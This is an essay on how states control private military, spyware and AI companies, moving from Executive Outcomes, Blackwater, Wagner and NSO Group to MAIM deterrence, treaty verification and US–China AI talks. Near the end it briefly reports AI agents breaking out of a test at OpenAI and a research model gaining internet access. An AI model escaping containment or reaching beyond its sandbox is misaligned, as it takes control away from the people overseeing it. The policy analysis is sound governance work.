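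Executive Outcomes doesn't seem to have defied South Africa, its home state. Deborah Avant's *Selling Security* cites many reports that the company met regularly with Nelson Mandela's government and shared intelligence with it, and its work in Angola fitted official policy. The government still objected to the company, partly because many of its men had fought for apartheid, and partly because a company was choosing which wars South Africans joined.

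A 1998 South African law required government permission for military services abroad. Executive Outcomes closed within a year, but its staff were soon working for other companies, some of them still in Sierra Leone. By March 2000, fewer than a handful of South African companies had applied for an export licence. The first successful prosecution came in 2003.

### Three kinds of control

Avant distinguishes three kinds of control over force. Functional control concerns how effectively force serves the state's goals. Political control concerns who decides on its use. Social control concerns how well its use fits public values, including the idea that only states may wage war. Avant argues that once force is for sale, a state can't maximize all three at once.

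South Africa kept its political process and its principles, but lost influence over what its companies did abroad. The United States made the opposite choice by licensing exports of military services and buying heavily from the same companies, which gave them a commercial reason to act in line with American policy.

In 1994 the State Department licensed MPRI, a company of retired American officers, to work with Croatia's army. This let the United States help Croatia against the Serbs while remaining officially neutral. The officials Avant interviewed were mostly happy with such arrangements, but Congress learned of a contract in advance only if it was worth more than $50 million.

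MPRI also changed the rules it worked under. In 1998 the State Department's Africa office refused it a licence to advise Equatorial Guinea because of the country's human rights record. MPRI's retired generals then visited senior officials and members of Congress to argue that engagement would improve the country's behaviour, and that the country would otherwise hire someone worse. The department approved the contract in spring 2000, although neither the contract nor the evidence on human rights had changed. Some officials had favoured engagement all along, but Avant notes that they were losing the argument until MPRI joined them.

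The effects also depend on how capable a state already is. *State capacity and contracting for security* (Avant, 2005) predicts that strong states lose some efficiency when they outsource work their own forces could do, whereas weak states may gain abilities they would otherwise lack. But weak states are the least able to supervise a contractor. Sierra Leone fits this fairly well, since its government won battles with Executive Outcomes' help and fell four months after the company left.

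### Blackwater and Wagner

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. Iraq couldn't prosecute them because the American-led occupation had exempted contractors from Iraqi law. Blackwater had done well by the narrowest measure of functional control, since no diplomat under its protection had died, but it had badly damaged what the United States was trying to do in Iraq.

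The State Department nevertheless renewed Blackwater's contract in 2008. It replaced Blackwater as its guard force in Baghdad only after Iraq refused the company an operating licence in January 2009. By then Iraq had also negotiated an end to the contractors' immunity. Blackwater changed its name, its founder sold it, and in 2010 the CIA gave it a new contract worth about $100 million. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

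Russia used the Wagner group with even less supervision. The businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin ran Wagner, which fought in Ukraine from 2014 and later in Syria, Libya and several other African countries. Russian law forbids mercenary work, so the Kremlin could deny any connection with the group. In June 2023 the defence ministry told all such units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused, seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow.

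Yevgeny Prigozhin called off Wagner's June 2023 march on Moscow within a day, about 200 km from the city. Vladimir Putin then said that the state had paid Wagner more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) over the previous year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August, and the defence ministry took over most of Wagner's work, in Africa largely through a new force called Africa Corps. Unlike the English East India Company, Wagner had turned its soldiers on its home state. But that state supplied its money and much of its ammunition, so it could hardly have fought for long.

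### The Montreux Document and the industry code

Seventeen states, including Iraq, Sierra Leone, South Africa and the United States, agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008. It covers states that hire military companies, states where the companies operate and states where they are based. One part restates existing law. For example, a state may not hire a company to command a prisoner-of-war camp, because the Geneva Conventions reserve that job for an officer. The other part recommends good practices, such as licensing companies and checking their past conduct.

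The document is not itself binding, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that states must still obey the rules the document restates. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, in *The Montreux Document*, counts 59 participating states, which do not include Russia.

An industry code followed in 2010. Companies that join promise to use force only to defend themselves or others, to vet and train their guards, and to report incidents. An association in Geneva monitors them and can expel them, but it can't fine or jail anyone. The code covers guarding rather than fighting wars, so it would have done little to restrain Wagner even if Wagner had joined. It matters most where a large customer requires it, as the State Department has for its main contract for guarding diplomats.

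### NSO Group and Israel's export licences

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, a program that lets a customer secretly read a phone's messages and listen through its microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, to fight crime and terrorism, but researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians in many countries.

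Israel's defence ministry must license every sale of the Pegasus spyware. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama moved towards Israel in important United Nations votes after getting Pegasus, and that sales to Arab governments helped prepare Israel's 2020 diplomatic agreements with Arab states. Timing alone can't prove that Pegasus changed any votes. Israel's refusals are clearer evidence that it uses licensing for foreign policy. It reportedly turned down Ukraine to avoid angering Russia, a reason unrelated to whether Ukraine would have misused the program.

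NSO has always maintained that it can't see what its customers collect. On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that it had full access to what Poland's previous government gathered by spying on him and others. Tusk has an interest in damaging that government. But *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) also quotes Amnesty International, whose study of NSO's internal documents found that the company runs part of the infrastructure and monitors customers' systems. That is less than full access, but much more involvement than an arms maker has after delivering a rifle.

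### Blacklist, executive order and lawsuit

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its export blacklist. American companies have since needed a licence to supply NSO with technology, and the department reviews licence applications with a "presumption of denial", as Techdirt reported in *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Later that month Israel cut the list of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. This seems to be the clearest case of one state's pressure changing another's licensing.

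American agencies had been interested in spyware themselves. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration used Graphite, a program similar to Pegasus from the Israeli-founded company Paragon, and that the FBI wanted Pegasus but backed out. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant risk to American security or that foreign governments might misuse, but he did not ban all spyware.

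WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 for using its network to target about 1,400 people. WhatsApp won on liability in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton then cut the punitive damages to $4 million, nine times the compensation, and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again, as CyberScoop reported in *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

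NSO seemed to fear this injunction far more than the damages. It told the court that the order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and it has appealed. Although the company is blacklisted, it argued in another filing, perhaps sensibly, that the order would keep the US government from using its products.

Enforcing the injunction was difficult. In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking it, relying on a Meta engineer who linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO. Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had kept its detection methods secret, and she found the remaining evidence too thin (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had good reason for the secrecy, because NSO could have used the details to avoid detection.

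Victims without a large company behind them have done worse in court. On 30 September 2026, a court in the same district dismissed a suit by journalists from the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The journalists' lawyers plan to appeal.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools. Its April 2025 code of practice asks states to oversee their own use of such tools, control exports and help victims. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among its first supporters.

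### New owners and old customers

In 2025 a group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars, subject to approval by Israel's defence export agency (CTech, *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*). The company had once borrowed about $500 million. Its new executive chairman, David Friedman, was Trump's ambassador to Israel and hopes to use his American connections, according to TechSpot. NSO told reporters that its headquarters will stay in Israel and that the Israeli defence ministry still regulates it (SC Media). Although NSO now has American owners, it was still on the American blacklist in June 2026, which leaves it with very limited access to American suppliers.

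Paragon did much better. An American investment firm reportedly bought it for $500 million in late 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The White House suspended it within two weeks to check whether it complied with Biden's order, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025.

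Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks American ownership let ICE get around the order. Ownership may have helped, but the order also covers misuse by foreign governments, and Graphite had been used against about 90 people in various countries, including journalists.

Whether ICE still uses Graphite is unclear. The contract closed on 20 January 2026, and the government says it has no relationship with Paragon or its buyer. But KETR reported in *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) that ICE's acting director told members of Congress in April that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for investigating terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. He apparently didn't name the tool, though Access Now believes it is Paragon's. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental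 Affairs Committee (2026), complained in July that his staff had been asking ICE about Graphite since December 2025 without getting a real answer. Avant's point about political control applies closely here, since the executive branch bought the tool and Congress couldn't find out how it was used.

European governments are not much more forthcoming. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes victims who spend years in court while governments plead national security. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reports that someone used Pegasus to hack a member of the European Parliament's spyware inquiry while it was under way. Poland is an exception. Prosecutors there announced charges against nine people in December 2026, after voters had replaced the government that did the spying.

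### Which controls worked

| Control | What it changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Executive Outcomes closed, and Israel sold to fewer countries | Former staff went on working elsewhere, and approved customers could still misuse what they bought |
| Loss of customers | Blackwater lost its work in Baghdad | It won other American contracts under a new name |
| Loss of suppliers | NSO probably lost much of its value | Competitors took over some of the business |
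| Liability | NSO owes damages and may not target WhatsApp | Breaches of the injunction are hard to prove |
| Voluntary codes | Guard companies accept standards when a customer insists | Companies and states that don't join |

Access to the American market probably had the most influence on these companies. NSO lost that access and sold for a fraction of its old debts, while Paragon stayed acceptable to Washington and sold for perhaps ten times as much as NSO. The US blacklist can't explain the whole difference, because NSO also had debts and lawsuits. But Paragon evidently thought its reputation was worth protecting. It told the newspaper Haaretz that it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies after Italy declined its help in finding out whether the agencies had spied on a journalist.

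Licences worked well against a company that wanted to stay legal, but poorly against people who could move. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) reports that the Atlantic Council's map of the spyware market covers 435 entities in 42 countries. Many of these are investors or suppliers rather than spyware makers, but they still give people many places to go. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) found that NSO's former chief executive went on to new ventures, including in AI, with old colleagues.

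On the whole, states used these industries far more than they restrained them. Most restraints came when a company had become a danger or an embarrassment to a government. South Africa acted when it thought its authority was at stake, Russia when Wagner marched on Moscow, and the United States partly because spyware had been used against its own officials. Pegasus is still in use. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used it to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade that year. The best evidence for restraint is that companies selling whole combat units, as Executive Outcomes did, became rare for a while afterwards, although Wagner later revived the business on a much larger scale.

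### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies are much larger than NSO. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $94 billion, more than a thousand times what NSO sold for. Damages of $167 million would have been a disaster for NSO, but they would be about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic raised. A court would probably need an injunction to change a frontier developer's behaviour.

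Size makes AI companies easier to control in another way. Avant argues that South Africa's law failed partly because military companies have little capital and no ties to a territory, so they can dissolve and start again somewhere else. A frontier developer can't do that because it is tied to its data centres. Its researchers can leave, as the staff of Executive Outcomes did, but they would find it much harder to rebuild what they left.

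A government's threat to stop buying is weaker against AI companies because they sell mostly to civilians. Blackwater, by contrast, got most of its revenue from the US government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because the contract was a small part of its business. A government that can't make this threat has to use its legal powers or keep several suppliers. *Contracting out to Private Military and Security Companies* (Tzifakis, 2012) recommends keeping several suppliers for military services and opening every contract to competition, which ICE did not do when it bought Graphite.

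Licensing each customer, as Israel does, suits a product with one use and a few dozen buyers. It would be unworkable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with everyday tasks, but it could work for models that only selected organisations may use. Mythos Preview, which could hack software and was limited to approved users, was much closer to Pegasus in this respect than to ChatGPT, though Anthropic offered it for finding and fixing software flaws. If the US government regularly decides which foreign governments get the best models, it will have the same diplomatic tool that Israel had in Pegasus, and the same temptation to judge customers by their votes and alliances instead of by how they would use the product.

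It is harder for AI companies to claim, as NSO does, that they can't see what customers do, because they already ban users they link to foreign states. But the claim does hold for a model on a government's classified network, as the Pentagon dispute showed, so AI companies most resemble spyware companies when their models are put to the most sensitive uses.

Avant's warning about political control probably matters most for a democracy. The US executive branch has dealt with AI companies largely through contracts, requests and voluntary accords, which are quick and flexible because Congress doesn't have to vote on them. MPRI's licence for Croatia was quick and flexible for the same reason. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 may have been a good idea, but legislators had no more part in it than in the decision to help Croatia.

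## Do theories of nuclear deterrence and arms control fit privately built AI?

Licences, lawsuits and blacklists help a state control companies within its reach. Rival states need other ways to restrain each other, and in the nuclear age they relied mainly on deterrence and arms control. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would hurt the other side more than the action would benefit it. In arms control, states agree on limits and check that the other side keeps them. Many proposals for AI borrow from both, although strategists developed these ideas for weapons that governments owned.

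### What the theories assume

Deterrence theory in its usual form makes four assumptions:

1. The opponent is identifiable and decides as one.
2. Each side knows roughly what the other can do.
3. The threat is credible, meaning that the opponent believes the other side can and will carry it out.
4. The opponent controls its weapons and can hold them back if it chooses.

Private ownership weakens the first assumption most. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could trade missiles in Turkey for missiles in Cuba because each could order his own side to remove them. Their control was imperfect, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis. But its pilot had no authority to set policy, whereas several American companies may lawfully decide for themselves what AI to train.

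The second assumption fits data centres better than models. Satellites can find a large data centre about as easily as they can find a missile field, but they can't show how capable the model inside is, and even the home government may not know. The third can still hold because a company's home state has forces to retaliate with, even if the company doesn't. The fourth fails for open-weight models, which nobody can hold back after release.

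Arms control assumes that states can count the weapons they limit, that they hold those weapons themselves, and that inspectors can examine them. New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. States could count AI chips in much the same way, but counting models would be nearly pointless because they are easy to copy and their size doesn't show how dangerous they are. Companies also hold most of the chips, so inspectors under an AI treaty would have to enter the premises of firms that had not signed it.

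### Who owned the bomb

Private contractors did much of the work of building the atomic bomb, but they did not own the plutonium and uranium they produced. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote this arrangement into law by making a new federal commission the owner of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The act exempted research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time, a threshold somewhat like the ones AI laws now use. A second Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let companies own power reactors under licence. The government owned their fuel until 1964 and never gave up ownership of the weapons.

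A nuclear contractor that disagreed with the government could leave, but the government kept the plutonium. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric took over the same reactors. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its model weights after its dispute with the Pentagon. The United States also started with a state monopoly on nuclear technology and loosened it in 1954, whereas frontier AI started in private hands. A government that wanted to own it would have to take it from shareholders and presumably pay them.

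The 1954 act may be the better model for AI. Private ownership doesn't rule out international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects reactors that private power companies own in countries such as Japan. Governments signed the agreements that allow this, and the companies have to admit the inspectors.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

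Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage such a project than let it finish. If each side knows that the other will do this, neither should make a bid for dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

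The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But that doctrine threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and so reject criticisms that judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A saboteur need not identify itself, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to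 hold back no matter who is responsible.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes the United States leads in AI, splits the argument into three claims, and gives rough odds for each. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent). The second is that China would then commit sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these odds gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The odds are one person's guesses, but they show that the argument can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

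### When the target is a company's data centre

Delaney acknowledges that he treats the United States as one decision-maker even though private companies make key decisions about AI. He expects the government to take a more active role once sabotage begins. That seems likely, but a threat is supposed to work before any sabotage begins, while the companies are still making those decisions.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what precedents exist for sabotaging private projects, and whether governments, which are slow, could develop the methods in time. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is a partial precedent. Hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea wrecked the film studio's computers and threatened cinemas that showed *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony cancelled the release. President Obama publicly called this a mistake, Sony released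 the film after all, and the United States imposed sanctions on North Korea.

Sony could concede by itself because a film release is a company's decision. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run, but it couldn't promise that its competitors would stop, or that its home state wouldn't pay someone else to continue. A rival state that wanted a lasting concession would have to get it from the developer's government.

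The US government might have trouble carrying out an agreement with China to stop AI training runs. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic was an export control. Stopping a training run that exports nothing would need some other authority, and no American statute clearly provides it. A president could therefore make an agreement in Beijing that required a new law or the companies' consent to carry out. The Chinese government would have less trouble with its own companies.

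Washington may also not want to concede. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, argues that when private companies develop AI, officials may let them continue for fear that any intervention would spoil the country's chance of winning. The country can then race without any official deciding to, so there is no decision for a foreign threat to reverse.

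International law does not oblige the United States to retaliate for an attack on a company. But bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on American territory whoever owned the building, and a president would face enormous pressure to respond. A cyberattack that covertly ruined a training run would leave more room for restraint, as the sanctions over the Sony hack suggest. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 are a poor test because the United States was already fighting Iran.

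The damage from an attack on a data centre is harder to contain when the AI company rents its computers. Anthropic trains its models on other companies' machines, which may also serve hospitals and banks. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, but companies choose sites for their land and electricity.

MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for people who prefer MAIM to a race. But companies have an incentive to secure their projects, and a developer that guards its model weights against theft may unintentionally weaken deterrence between two governments.

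### Objections and replies

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research institute RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage would be about as badly off as if it were sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Suppose success is worth 100, finishing the project costs another 10, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. Stopping would be the better choice only if sabotage worked more than 90 percent of the time.

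The rival could add a punishment, such as an attack on the power grid that does 50 worth of damage to the country. Continuing would then be worth 10 − 50 = −40 to the country. But most of that damage would fall on people outside the company, so a company that considered only its own gains would still value continuing at close to 10 and would carry on. Threats of punishment can persuade a government without persuading the company, and they work only if the government can and will stop the company.

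Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats help even if they don't stop a determined rival. They can steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defences, and a rival that ignores them reveals its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the smaller claim that threats can slow a project, rather than the original claim that they can deter it.

A second dispute concerns the red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. MIRI adds that developers could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic fits this worry, since research there was becoming more automated with no obvious point at which to object. David Abecassis, another critic,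 thinks a recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that vague red lines can also deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

They also want inspections to make the red line clearer. MIRI calls this circular because states would need the threat to win inspections, but would need inspections to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja's examples of ambiguity don't fully answer this, because a blackout is visible, while a recursion inside a company's data centre might not be.

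MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI developers, who can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

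The United States and China are also probably only months apart in AI, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether such a small lead could give either a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. If they are wrong, states have much less reason to resort to bombing.

Other authors would rather reduce the fear that motivates the threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making countries resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience seems to suit private development better than MAIM does, since a government can strengthen its own defences without knowing what each foreign company is training.

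### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear treaties are because it regulates a large private industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, so a simple ban on dangerous substances would have closed harmless factories. The convention works in five steps:

1. **States take on duties.** Each of the 193 members promises never to make, hold or use chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical unless its purpose is a permitted one and the quantity fits that purpose.
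2. **They pass national laws.** A member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what it may not do itself.
3. **They declare private plants above certain thresholds.** A plant generally reports to its own government, which reports to the treaty's organisation in The Hague. The threshold is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol and 30 tonnes for phosgene, a former war gas that makers of plastics use in bulk.
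4. **They admit inspectors.** Larger plants receive routine visits. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, although none seems ever to have done so.
5. **They destroy their weapons.** By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared.

American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to approve it, partly because it restricts trade with countries that don't join. Belfield proposes a similar incentive for AI, in which an International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. The chip supply chain would make this restriction easier to enforce, since many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

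*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a stricter treaty, under which states would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit less effective. Barnett works at MIRI, but many of the difficulties he identifies would affect milder treaties too.

| Step in the chemical treaty | Equivalent for AI | Where it breaks |
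|---|---|---|
| States renounce chemical weapons | States renounce certain models or training runs | They have not agreed on what to ban |
| National laws bind companies | Licensing or disclosure laws bind developers | Nowhere in principle, if legislatures act |
| Plants above a threshold report | Data centres and training runs above a threshold report | The threshold soon becomes outdated |
| Inspectors visit | Inspectors check what the chips are doing | The evidence includes trade and military secrets |
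| States destroy their stocks | Developers delete dangerous models | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |

The first step is difficult because few governments want chemical weapons in peacetime, while nearly all want capable AI. Chesterman notes that the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the trenches of the First World War, and that institutions of this kind usually follow a crisis. AI has not caused a comparable disaster.

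A more technical problem is that a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take 1,000 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in about 14 months at the fast rate. Treaty updates can be slow. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in 2020, more than two years after attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in England.

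It may also be unclear who should report. A chemical company usually knows what is in its tanks, but a cloud company may have promised not to look at what its customers compute. The owner of the chips could declare them and the developer could declare the training run, but inspectors would then have to match the two declarations.

Chemical inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance without learning everything about how the factory works. Even so, American law forbids them to send samples to laboratories abroad. Checking an AI training run could require far more sensitive information, and Anthropic has already removed technical evidence from a report for fear of helping competitors. Barnett hopes monitors could tell training from ordinary use without seeing the details. If states didn't trust these methods, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were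 off, but they would lose the chips' benefits. Governments might also refuse to open military data centres to a rival.

The last step, removing dangerous models that already exist, probably can't be made to work. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may require 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. Barnett therefore concludes that a treaty should prevent dangerous models from being built instead of trying to remove them later.

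### When a state answers for a company

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. But if a company trains the system to sell it, it is far from obvious that the company's home state has committed any act.

International law generally does not hold a state responsible for what private companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main exceptions in 2001. A state is responsible when a company exercises governmental authority granted by the state's law, when the state directs or controls the company's conduct, or when the state later adopts that conduct as its own. The test of control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that it was not responsible for the rebels'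 abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred.

A state can still be at fault for failing to prevent harm. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the United States.

Suppose AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, as some did in July 2026, and disabled a hospital in China. The US government had not directed them, so it would probably not be responsible for the attack itself. China would have a better claim if Washington had known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps to address it. This gives governments a slightly perverse incentive not to ask what companies are doing, since officials who never ask are harder to accuse of knowing.

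Space law removes that incentive. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and continuously supervise those companies. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which did not. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites, and the US government replied, although SpaceX operates the satellites.

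An equivalent article for AI would partly restore the identifiable opponent that deterrence theory relies on, because every frontier developer would have a government responsible for it. It would work best for training, which happens at a few large sites that a state can license one by one. States would probably not accept responsibility for everything people later do with a model. China, for example, would be responsible for what anyone in the world did with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

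### Restraint in 2026

A government can also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could make public promises, knowing that breaking them would damage its reputation, or have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the rules that shape a model's behaviour. The problem with both measures is that dominance might be worth more to the United States than its reputation. A new president may also disregard promises made by the previous one.

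Patell and Guest concentrate on the government because its armed forces would presumably carry out any attack, whoever built the AI. Rivals may also assume that the company and the government work together. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A company's independence would do little to reassure rivals who think this way. But any rule inside a model still depends on the company's cooperation, since the company writes the rules and can change them in the next version.

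The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about such risks. Their delegations were mismatched at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. At their Washington summit in September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

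After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Governments command their own armies, so private ownership is not the main obstacle here. The principle is close to the limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The two positions may still be consistent, since the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit.

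The incident channel depends much more on companies. The nuclear hotline of 1963 connected two governments that knew about their own missiles, but the White House can warn Beijing about an accident at an AI company only after learning of it. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident to a state office.

OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models when the September summit took place. The pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that frontier training now has no live internet access. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

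OpenAI's pause shows that a developer can stop its most advanced work without an order or a treaty. But OpenAI acted because its own containment had failed, and its competitors did not promise to wait. It gave up only 11 days of work, a small loss if rivals are months behind but a larger one if Anthropic or Google is close. China could not have relied on the pause, because OpenAI could end it at any time and no foreign inspector was there to confirm it.

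OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A treaty could use such a system, but governments would first have to agree on who may give the order, and inspectors would need to check that OpenAI had no chips outside the system's control.
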